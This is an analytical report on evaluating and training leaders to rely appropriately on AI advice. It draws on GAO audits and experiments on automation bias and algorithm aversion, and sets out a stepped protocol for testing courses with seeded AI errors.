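Schools tend to measure what their supervisors ask about. In GAO's *Professional Military Education* (2020), auditors could report that 48 of 216 seminars at the Army's Command and General Staff College lacked a required student from the sea services, and that every programme they reviewed had civilian accreditation. But they found that the Office of the Secretary of Defense "is limited in its ability to assess" the programmes' effectiveness. In its 2018 strategy, the Department of Defense had criticised military education for focusing on "the accomplishment of mandatory credit at the expense of lethality and ingenuity".

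The problem predates the current interest in AI. GAO's *Military Education* (2004) found that the Department of Defense had no specific goals or metrics for distance learning in its military schools. In 2020 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told joint programmes to build their courses around what graduates should know and be able to do, instead of a list of topics. This change could allow courses to test judgment. But according to GAO's *Nuclear Enterprise* (2025), the deadline for the change was unclear, and the services interpreted it differently, with dates ranging from 2027 to 2029.

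Units have a similar problem. Nathan Fry, a National Guard battalion commander, and Daniel Yeboah, an engineer, write in *Homo Post Machina* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Army evaluators mark each task in a training event "go" or "no-go", usually on paper. A "go" doesn't show whether the unit barely passed, or whether one exceptional leader carried it. Fry says that in more than 20 years he has never seen a unit combine these forms rigorously. He also thinks the Army's personnel evaluation reports do too little to measure how well leaders perform. He doesn't discuss AI advice, but a report that records a leader's decisions poorly is unlikely to show whether she used such advice well.

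Fry and Yeboah tried an alternative with a National Guard unit. Evaluators used a phone app to score squad leaders on 20 to 40 items per mission, giving five points for "trained", three for "practiced" and one for "untrained". By the end of the first day, commanders could see that planning procedures and terrain models were common weaknesses, and they changed the next day's training. Fry runs a startup in this field, so he has an interest in the result, and he gives no scores to show that the next company did better. But the trial suggests that evaluators can record far more than pass or fail during an ordinary exercise, and adding a few items on AI advice would be a small change.

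Putting those items into personnel reports would be riskier. If promotion depended on them, an officer might overrule good advice to look independent, or follow bad advice because doing so is easier to defend. A school would learn more from scores that stay out of an officer's file, at least until it knows how people respond to being scored.

GAO can recommend changes but can't force the department to make them. The table shows what has happened to its recommendations on measurement and related information, including those in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its audit of the department's AI workforce.

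| Audit | What GAO recommended | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Military education, 2020 | Measures of performance, including costs | Open; in January 2025 the department planned guidance by September 2026 |
| Wargaming, 2023 | Standards for reporting data, and a fix for scattered systems | Open; no update from the department as of December 2025 |
| AI workforce, 2023 | Someone responsible for defining the workforce, and a timeline | Open; no new information as of September 2025 |
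| Joint military education, 2025 | A deadline for courses based on outcomes | The department partly agreed |
| AI purchases, 2026 | Policies that require staff to collect lessons learned | All four agencies agreed |

GAO has closed three of the ten recommendations from its wargaming audit, after the Navy, Air Force and Space Force set standards for the education or qualifications of people who run wargames. But the department still has no common rule about what a game must record.

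These audits are evidence that measurement is generally weak, but GAO did not check how well officers use AI advice, and its wargaming audit excluded games held for teaching. All five audits are American, so other countries may do better or worse.

### Too many measures

Instructors who want to measure how people work with AI have too many measures to choose from. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, reviewed 110 articles and found more than 150 measures of teamwork. They write that many developers of AI teammates use their own test plans and measures, which makes findings hard to compare. Developers have little reason to change this, because their own tests can suit their products and nobody requires them to use others.

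Many of the measures are also expensive or slow. Hidalgo and colleagues note that messages between team members are plentiful but difficult to analyse, that physiological measures need sensors, and that long surveys take people away from the task. Questionnaires are easier to reuse but may not suit the new purpose. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025), a catalogue of measures for a training testbed, includes a 1993 scale of communication and cooperation that its developers hadn't checked against a similar measure. Researchers also disagree about how to measure reliance, so two careful evaluators can report different figures for the same decisions.

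### The case against one standard

A single compulsory test would make results easier to compare, but the tasks it would have to cover have little in common. A Patriot crew has seconds to judge one track, while an emergency manager may have all afternoon to plan an evacuation. If one college scores 80% on air defence and another scores 70% on flood planning, nobody can conclude that the first teaches better. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) criticises researchers for putting a wide range of teams under one definition. Wargaming officials also told GAO that a "one size fits all" approach would limit what their games can do.

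Schools also have an incentive to teach to a shared test. If instructors know that three of every ten recommendations in the exam are wrong, their students will learn to look for three. Those students may then be far too suspicious of a real system that is wrong one time in fifty. A school under pressure to raise its score could also choose easier cases.

The most serious objection to a standard measure is that it can count the most harmful errors the same as minor ones. Suppose two managers each judge 20 cases correctly and then receive wrong advice on all of them. Both keep their own answer in 18 cases, so each has an RSR of 90%. One manager's two mistakes lead her to evacuate empty warehouses, while the other's leave patients in hospitals that flood. A ministry that saw only the scores would rate the managers equally.

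### A small common core

These objections apply much more strongly to a common test or score than to a common record. Organisers could agree to record the same few facts about each scored decision while still choosing their own cases and adding whatever else they need. Evaluators who prefer different measures could then calculate them from the same data.

| Record for each scored decision | What it is for |
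|---|---|
| First judgment, AI advice, final decision and reference answer | Calculating accuracy, RAIR and RSR |
| Software version, and whether planners seeded an error | Separating changes in people from changes in software |
| How the leader received the advice, and how long she had | Telling a poor decision from a poor briefing |
| The leader's experience and earlier training with AI | Comparing similar groups |
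| The harm a wrong decision would do | Keeping costly errors visible |

The last row would have shown a difference between the two managers. Schools would share the form but not the cases, so students would find it harder to prepare for particular errors. Tasks would still differ, so evaluators should compare flood exercises with other flood exercises. They would gain most from repeated runs of similar exercises, where they also most need to pool small groups.

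Local additions could come from the longer list in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which proposes measures of the team's performance, the effects on its human members and how smoothly people and AI work together. These include appropriate reliance, creativity, mental effort and recovery from misunderstandings. Few exercises could collect them all, so a crisis team might choose recovery and a planning staff creativity.

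Military organisations already share some principles in a related field, wargaming. GAO identified ten sets of guidance on wargame quality in use across the US Defense Department and found 13 principles that they share. Officials generally accepted the 13 as basic but wanted to keep their separate guidance.

Military educators from NATO and partner countries have written a shared template for describing training scenarios that use AI. The template, published in the Partnership for Peace Consortium's *AI in Military ETEE ADL* (2025), has fields for the learners, the goals and the data collected. An accompanying rubric covers seven categories, and evaluators mark each point as working well, a minor concern or a serious concern. Institutions can adapt both to local needs. The rubric rates AI tools for teaching, such as tutoring software, so it would need new fields to cover leaders' decisions.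 It is also a first version, and its supporters still have to persuade busy institutions to fill it in.

Some officials told GAO that they didn't upload their wargames to the Pentagon's repository partly because so few others did. But the department requires sponsors who take money from its Wargaming Incentive Fund to upload information about their games. It could also require the common record in return for funding exercises with AI.

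## What experiments show about whether training improves decisions

To test whether training improves decisions made with AI advice, researchers have to train some people and not others, give both groups advice that is sometimes wrong, and compare their decisions. They should choose at random who gets the training, because otherwise the trained group may have been better from the start. Few experiments meet these conditions. Many compare groups that already differed, or test only people who all took the same course.

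### The West Point study

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets an aircraft-recognition task. Two of the researchers had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. To form a group similar to the cadets, they selected 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

Each person judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and part of it was sometimes hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually got advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers therefore had all four records needed to score a decision.

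The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1% of cases), according to the paper. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the first difference as an effect of training, but Kahn and colleagues write that they can't prove this.

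The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They had passed a selective admissions process, and 59% of them had studied science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. Large language models also came into everyday use between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of participants' first answers, but their knowledge of AI could easily affect whether they take its advice.

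The cadets were also much better at the task. In five practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, about what they would get by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a system that may be wrong. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and experience with AI, but five practice answers are a crude measure of skill. In the same analysis, people who knew more about AI and had used it more were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which we would not expect if teaching about AI explained the cadets' advantage.

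The percentages are also hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at the easier cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals, 516 cases for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number of all easier cases with AI advice (for the cadets, 236 people × 5 cases × 44% is 519). The advice was wrong in only about half of those. The cadets therefore followed wrong advice in 20 of roughly 258 cases (about 8%), and the public in 143 of roughly 796 (18%). A separate analysis in the paper, limited to wrong advice, gives almost exactly these figures. Both groups thus followed wrong advice at about twice the headline rates, though the cadets still did so about half as often as the public.

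The figures for rejecting correct advice have a worse problem. The cadets' 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine in ten of the cases in which the AI was right. But people can only reject advice they disagree with, and even someone guessing between two answers would agree with correct advice half the time. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and kept it. The claim that cadets and the public are equally averse to AI therefore has little support. Kahn and colleagues recorded participants' first answers, so they could settle the question by publishing RAIR, the share of useful corrections people accepted, for each group.

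The most encouraging result is that cadets changed more of their answers after advice from an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5%) than from one described as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The public changed 11.7% and 11.4%, so the description made almost no difference to them. Courses try to teach people to ask how well a system has been tested, but that habit couldn't help the cadets here because the researchers made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often.

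Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the results suggest training against automation bias could be effective. He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Physicians who had already taken a course

Three randomised trials from Pakistan tested physicians who had all been trained in AI. The trials had no untrained group, so they can't show how much the training helped, only what mistakes physicians still make after it.

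In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. But the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians may have rejected good advice or asked the model poor questions. Either way, their training hadn't taught them to get the full benefit of the model. The paper concludes that physicians need AI education, which may be true, but the trial tested access to a model rather than the effect of training.

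The second trial tested for the opposite error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025; registered as *Trust or Verify?*) reports the results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had seen the errors.

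The group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were lower by an average of about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to view the recommendations, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss was presumably larger among those who viewed them.

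Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the result shows that people can spend 20 hours learning about AI, including how to criticise its output, and still not reliably catch its mistakes. Most of the courses described earlier are much shorter.

The third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested help given at the moment of decision. In it, 72 trained physicians saw recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a coloured traffic light that rated each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, although plausible values for the difference range from 1.4 to 13.9.

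The researchers call the traffic light a nudge, but it did more than remind physicians to pay attention. It gave them a second opinion by averaging the ratings of three other language models, and the gain may have come from that extra information. Similarly, a flood manager's agency could run a second forecast, which might improve her decisions more than another day of training would. However, the second forecast wouldn't reveal a flaw that both forecasts shared.

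### Facts and warnings

Teaching facts about AI reliably changes what people say about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. Afterwards, 141 of them rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people who had used other material. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the other group's fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54. The paper suggests this was because both sets of material discussed the limitations of AI. An emergency manager who left a lecture trusting all AI advice less would probably reject more right forecasts as well as more wrong ones.

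*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people answered law-school admission questions and estimated numbers from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer about relying on the AI. Others saw highlighting on words for which the model's uncertainty was high, or advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each of the three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly. False confidence would be particularly dangerous in leaders, because their staff follow their example.

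Wider evidence on attempts to improve reliance is mixed. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the measures tested improved appropriate reliance in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Many of these measures changed what people saw on the screen rather than what they had learned. Still, a course designer can't safely assume that adding a warning will do no harm.

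A short course can change behaviour if people practise as well as listen. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model on a science task. The paper argues that pupils need practical skill in managing the tool as well as knowledge of how it works, because pupils who have learned to question explanations may still not do so when a model's answer is fluent and confident. It also recommends measuring what people do in addition to asking them. The workshop was for pupils, not commanders, but an officer who has memorised a list of biases may also fail to question a fluent, confident answer.

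### Skill with the tool

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports the most relevant experiment on tool skills. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to write prompts. They gave some of the consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong.

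About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the problem, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. The consultants who had learned more about using GPT-4 were more often misled by it. But on creative tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who had it did clearly better than those who didn't.

The overview did harm, possibly because it made the consultants more confident in the tool or led them to use it for more of the problem. The overview was brief, and today's models would probably solve that problem. But similar teaching is common, including in the Pentagon's sessions on GenAI.mil, and the consultants' results are a reason to test whether such sessions make people easier to mislead.

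This experiment doesn't show whether tool skills reduce under-reliance. They seem likely to, since people who can't get useful answers from a system will stop using it. But the physicians who scored below their own model had been trained specifically in using language models, so whatever skill they gained wasn't enough to close the gap.

### Exposure to errors

Another approach is to let trainees see the system fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the software give wrong diagnoses, while the rest were only warned that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. Even so, participants in general checked less than they should have, and some still followed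 a wrong diagnosis.

The study had only 24 participants, and they were monitoring machinery, so the result is a reason to try the method on leaders but not proof that it works for them. For a leader, the equivalent of checking the diagnosis would be asking the analyst for the underlying data before accepting the forecast.

People who see the system make errors may use it less even when it is right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 paper, one of the best known on algorithm aversion, is subtitled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people generate diagrams with an AI that was made to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it.

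It is partly sensible for trainees to rely less on a tool after seeing it fail, since a tool that fails half the time should be used less than one that fails a tenth of the time. It becomes a problem when they go from an exercise full of planted errors back to a system that is usually right. The simplest remedy is probably to tell them at the end of the exercise how often the real system fails and why the exercise was different. It would be worth testing whether this works.

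Anthis and colleagues also expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but they found no significant difference. If the same is true of leaders, the instructor gains little by planting glaring errors, and subtle ones are closer to what today's systems produce. Mistakes on easy cases can still be a useful clue that the model may be failing in a way its user doesn't understand, but people apparently didn't treat them as one.

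### Practice with feedback

People can learn from an AI adviser's errors only if they know the adviser was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants learned how far to rely on it when the researchers told them the true answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

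This is perhaps the most important result for anyone planning a course, because leaders often lack such feedback on the job. If the manager evacuates a building and it floods, she learns that the forecast was right. But a commander who strikes a target may never find out what it was, and an official who acts on a prediction of unrest may prevent the unrest and so never learn whether the prediction was right. Years of working with a system may not teach them when to trust it. In an exercise, the planners know the answer and can reveal it the same day.

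The same experiments suggest that knowledge of the subject also matters. Advisers who argued for the truth were more persuasive than those who argued for a falsehood only when people could talk with the advisers and were already confident of the true answer. So a general course on AI will probably not be enough for a commander who knows little about air defence.

Feedback also has to be explicit. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians wrong AI classifications together with evidence that contradicted them. In one experiment, a treatment worked equally well for two groups of patients. In another, it didn't work at all. The physicians could have worked this out from what they saw, but they trusted the classifications in both experiments, and in the second they didn't notice that the treatment was useless. Trainees may likewise learn little from a log of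 results that an instructor leaves them to study afterwards. Telling a manager which three wrong forecasts she accepted is more likely to help.

The experiments on consistently wrong assistants don't test whether people can learn to judge individual recommendations. People can learn whether to trust an adviser that is always wrong or always right, but a real decision-support system is usually right and occasionally wrong. To judge each recommendation, leaders need to learn where the system fails.

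Researchers have worked on this for several years under the name of onboarding. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes an early method. Before starting work, people decide a set of practice cases with the AI's help, and after each case they learn how they and the AI did. An algorithm picks the cases one at a time. It is based on the assumption that people have a mental rule for when to overrule the AI, and that each example changes the rule for similar cases, so it always picks the example that should improve the rule most. A flood instructor could do roughly the same by hand, choosing a narrow valley where the model fails, then a broad plain where it does well, and continuing until she has covered the main kinds of terrain.

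A later version produced a measurable gain on one task but not on another. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people looked for traffic lights in pictures of roads. People and the AI each got about 79% right alone, but people working with the AI got 77.2%. Onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4%. A simpler form of onboarding gave no significant gain, which suggests that the improvement came from learning where the AI was weak and not just from practice. Reminders during the task about when to rely on the AI added no further gain and slowed people down.

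Onboarding had no effect on the other task, which used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. People alone scored about 20 points lower than the AI on these questions, and with its help they reached around 75%, slightly above the AI alone. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to this gap and to the explanations the AI was already giving. When a system is far better than its user, overruling it rarely helps, so learning when to do so can't raise the user's score much. Onboarding should help most when leaders are about as good as their system but make different mistakes. Fewer leaders may be in that position as the systems improve.

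Teaching people where an AI system fails can also mislead them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that people who were taught the patterns in a language model's mistakes became better at predicting its failures in ten academic subjects and worse in four. Some of that may be chance. But a manager who has learned that the flood model fails in valleys might start to doubt it in every valley, including those where it does well. The paper recommends judging such teaching by whether people can predict the system's errors, instead of by the accuracy of the person and AI together. This is a good test of learning, but a school would still need to check whether people act on their predictions.

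### Which errors each kind of training reduces

| Training | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and warnings | Some disclaimers reduced it | Not clearly measured, but lower trust may increase it |
| Tool skills | A prompt-writing overview appears to have increased it | Not measured |
| Exposure to errors | People checked more, and some still followed wrong advice | People used the AI less as errors increased |
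| Practice with feedback | People learned to discount an adviser that was always wrong | No sign of an increase, but few direct measurements |

Of the four training methods, practice with feedback has the strongest support, mainly because it is the only one with evidence that people can learn to tell good advice from bad. That evidence comes from short tasks with clear answers. Exposure to errors has the second-strongest support, and most exercises could combine the two methods by planting errors in the AI's advice and then revealing them.

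The evidence in the right-hand column is weaker because researchers interested in safety tend to plant wrong advice and count who follows it, which gives them far less evidence about good advice that people rejected. In most of these experiments, a course could look successful just by making people reject advice more often.

### Experience and rank

None of the experiments above tested serving generals, ministers or heads of emergency agencies. The participants most like them were the cadets, who will be officers, and the physicians, who make serious decisions but mostly alone and about one patient at a time. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

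Studies of professionals suggest that experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
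|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. They had spent years learning to read mammograms, far longer than any course on AI lasts. A general's three decades of service may protect her to a similar degree from bad advice about logistics, for example, but she shouldn't expect more. Her experience may protect her less from bad advice about satellites if she has spent her career in the infantry.

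*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports smaller differences between tutors and online workers making decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its label were wrong 66% of the time, and online workers 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups didn't differ significantly on those questions, which hints that the tutors were better at resisting bad advice and not just better at the task. But when the AI gave only its reasoning, without highlighting anything, the difference between the groups was not significant.

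Level of training also seemed to matter in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents. Senior residents had about a tenth of the junior residents' odds of showing automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). With so few people, the true effect could be much smaller, and the paper calls for larger studies. As with the cadets, nobody assigned these residents, tutors or radiologists their level of experience, so the differences may arise partly because people who resist bad advice are more likely to stay in a profession and rise in it.

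Experience with AI advice can also lead people to reject good recommendations. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate, though participants weren't told this. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort participants spent comparing each recommendation with their own opinion. The decline was smaller when the system gave no advice on some decisions, chosen at random.

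Senior leaders are likely to think of themselves as experts, and they are short of time. The experiment suggests that fatigue alone may lead them to rely too little on the system, even if they haven't seen it make a mistake. People who didn't see themselves as experts tended to accept less of the remaining advice when the system withheld some of it, so an agency shouldn't assume that the same setting suits a minister and a new analyst.

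### Whether the effects last and transfer

The experiments don't show whether a school's graduates will still use what they learned a year later, with a different system. The workshop for middle-school pupils changed behaviour "at least in the short term", and the onboarding studies tested people on the task they had just practised. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a model of how people check AI output and retain what they learn from it, drawing on older research into whether training in statistical reasoning transfers after a delay. A theory of this kind can suggest what to measure, but someone still has to retest trainees after six months.

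Whether training transfers to a new AI system is equally uncertain. The two Pakistani trials with planted errors used different versions of ChatGPT, but they also used different physicians, so they can't show whether someone who learned to question one version would question the next. Knowledge of a system's weak spots is probably the least durable part of a course, because the weak spots change with every update. The habit of asking how a system has been tested might last longer. If West Point's teaching did make the cadets respond to information about how a system had been tested, they transferred a general lesson to an unfamiliar task, but the study can't confirm this for the reasons already given.

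Practice can also change how much a person needs the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people who checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Overall, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the people were right 75.1% of the time. But the AI was right only 60.5% of the time on 280 sentences it was unsure about, while the people's majority vote on them was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers tried ten ways of helping people check those sentences.

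At first, people did best when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its reasoning or verdict. The evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Although the AI stayed the same, the evidence stopped helping as people improved with practice, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

A course that improves leaders' own judgment could have the same effect. Suppose the flood manager has learned to read the gauges so well that she is now more accurate than the model in narrow valleys. The briefing format that helped her last spring, with the model's recommendation at the top, may now lead her away from right answers. Her school would miss this if it tested her only on the last day of the course.

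## How to test whether a course or exercise works

A school can test a course or exercise in seven steps.

1. State which decision should improve, and by how much.
2. Write cases with reference answers.
3. Choose a comparison.
4. Seed errors in the AI's advice.
5. Run the exercise under realistic conditions.
6. Score the decisions.
7. Retest the same people some months later, and on a changed AI system.

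The school should plan all seven before the first class, because the number of leaders it needs depends on how many errors each one will encounter. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a similar protocol for comparing software interfaces. Researchers would fix the task, the starting level of performance and the AI's errors in advance so that others could repeat the test.

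### The decision and the cases

"Better use of AI" is too vague to test. A school might instead predict that, after the course, the flood manager will accept fewer wrong forecasts for occupied buildings without rejecting more correct ones. The main measure is then how many wrong forecasts she accepts, and the number of correct forecasts she rejects is a check for harm. If the school instead tries ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference due to chance.

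The test should mainly measure people's decisions, because people can get better at judging their own performance without deciding any better. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice, some of them after a tutorial. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial cut the average error in their self-assessment by about a third. But it made no clear difference to how often people reached the right answer when the AI was wrong (the estimate was a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 8.9 to a rise of 6.0).

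The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is a good model for writing cases. Three independent car experts set the reference answers for 64 listings without seeing the AI's advice, and each participant judged only 16 of them. Using a large pool of listings was wise because the listings differed greatly in difficulty, while people hardly differed in how often they were right. The researchers estimated that if people judged an average listing correctly 64% of the time, they would be right only about 41% of the time on one that was a standard deviation harder. If a test gives everyone the same five wrong forecasts, the results may therefore depend more on those forecasts than on the course. The flood school could write cases for 60 buildings and draw 25 at random for each manager.

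### Choosing a comparison

A class may do better after a course than before it because the course helped, because the second set of cases was easier, or because the software improved. Each of the usual comparisons rules out some of these explanations.

| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Earlier differences between the groups, beyond chance, and events that affect both | Trained leaders may pass on what they learned |
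| Waiting list in random order | The same | Nobody is left untrained for a late retest |
| Staggered start across classes | Changes over time, if evaluators compare classes on the same date | With few classes, chance differences between them |
| Before and after, with matched cases | Differences between people, and uneven difficulty | Practice, outside events and new software |

The result of a randomised trial depends partly on what the comparison group does. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, report that studies comparing teaching with no teaching typically find gains of 0.7 to 1 standard deviation, while studies comparing two courses often find a difference of only 0.1 to 0.3. If the untrained managers do their usual work, a good result may show only that a day of thinking about floods helps.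 If they spend the day practising flood decisions without AI, a difference is better evidence that the teaching about AI works, but the school will need many more participants to detect it.

A waiting list makes random assignment easier to accept. Half the applicants take the course in spring and half in autumn, and everyone takes the test in summer. Any retest has to happen before the autumn course starts, or the school will have no untrained group to compare with.

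In a staggered start, which researchers call a stepped wedge, whole classes or units begin the course on different dates in random order. *The effect of training doctors in communication skills on women's satisfaction* describes a trial in Damascus that introduced a course to hospitals at four points, two months apart, until all the eligible doctors had taken it. *COmmuNity-engaged SimULation Training for Blood Pressure Control (CONSULT-BP)* assigned trainees at random to one of five start dates in each academic year. This design gave every trainee the course, as the participating programmes had insisted, and helped to separate the course's effect from the skill that trainees gain during a year anyway. According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, researchers who have no real doubt that a course works can't justify delaying it for some people just to measure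 its effect. But if a school has to phase in the course anyway, randomising the order gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations.

A school that assigns whole classes to take a course or go without it needs at least eight classes, four in each group, according to Hemming and Taljaard (2023) in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*. With six classes, there are only 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even if the course does nothing, there is a 10% chance that the trained classes will be either the best three or the worst three. With eight classes there are 70 ways, and the equivalent chance falls to 3%. *Evaluation of the clinical effectiveness of a work-based mentoring programme* reports a trial with only three groups, because the researchers had paired six physiotherapy sites to stop the training from spreading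 between them.

If trained managers tell untrained colleagues what they learned, the difference between the groups shrinks and the school will underestimate the course's effect. Hemming and Taljaard note that adding participants to make up for this contamination often takes fewer resources than assigning whole classes. Splitting each class at random is therefore usually better, unless the course trains a staff to work together.

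For a before-and-after test, the school needs two sets of cases. Half the students take set A before the course and set B after it, and the other half do the reverse, so any difference in difficulty cancels out. Students should still record a judgment in every case before seeing the advice. In a trip-planning experiment that Liu reanalysed, the share of people who were right despite wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, and most of that gap existed before anyone saw the advice.

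Medical researchers often test an AI tool by having the same people work with and without it, in random order. This design suits a tool, which researchers can switch off, but not a course, because people can't unlearn it on demand.

### Seeding errors

A seeded error should be one that the real system could make and the leader could catch. The easiest way to make seeded errors plausible is to use errors the system has actually made. Mishra and colleagues asked a language model to judge car listings, then used its judgments as the advice, selecting three correct ones for every wrong one. The National Academies committee wanted users of every AI system to record its errors in a shared repository, which would also give instructors realistic cases.

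If instructors have to write an error into the exercise themselves, they should include a clue that lets leaders find it. For example, a flood forecast might depend on a gauge that stopped updating at noon. The time of the last reading could be in an annex, or an analyst could know it and mention it if asked. Instructors can check the clue by giving the same material to a few experts. If the experts can't find the error, no leader should lose points for missing it.

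The AI's errors in a test should also vary in how convincing they look. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians whose first answer was right kept it 92% of the time when the wrong advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. The citation may not explain the whole gap, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, and those already persuaded may have been more likely to see support. Still, a test with only unsupported errors could make a class seem to resist almost all bad advice.

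The AI's errors should also vary in how much harm they would cause. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a simulated AI suggested the best target in five of eight trials, a mediocre target in two and the worst target in one. A flood exercise could include one forecast that is wrong by a few hours and another that fails to predict that a hospital will flood. Some errors should be false alarms and others missed floods, so that a leader can't do well by always evacuating.

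Most of the AI's advice should be right, and some of the right advice should look strange. For example, the model might correctly mark a house on a hill as likely to flood because a blocked drain runs beneath it. Without cases like this, leaders could score well by rejecting everything that surprises them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured both missed errors and needless doubt, but only two of its five tasks were free of errors, so a person's rate of needless doubt could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

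The school also has to choose an error rate. At a seeded rate of 20%, a leader has to make 25 decisions to meet five wrong recommendations, which takes about two hours at five minutes per decision. At a natural rate of 3%, she would have to make about 167 decisions, which would take nearly 14 hours. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how little a test without seeding can reveal about errors. Pathologists in that trial made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI was wrong in only 120 of them, and in 12 of those a pathologist adopted its error to harmful effect.

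The school should publish the error rate with its results, because people behave differently when errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?* advises caution in applying the mammogram study's figures to ordinary practice, and the study's high error rate is one reason for that caution.

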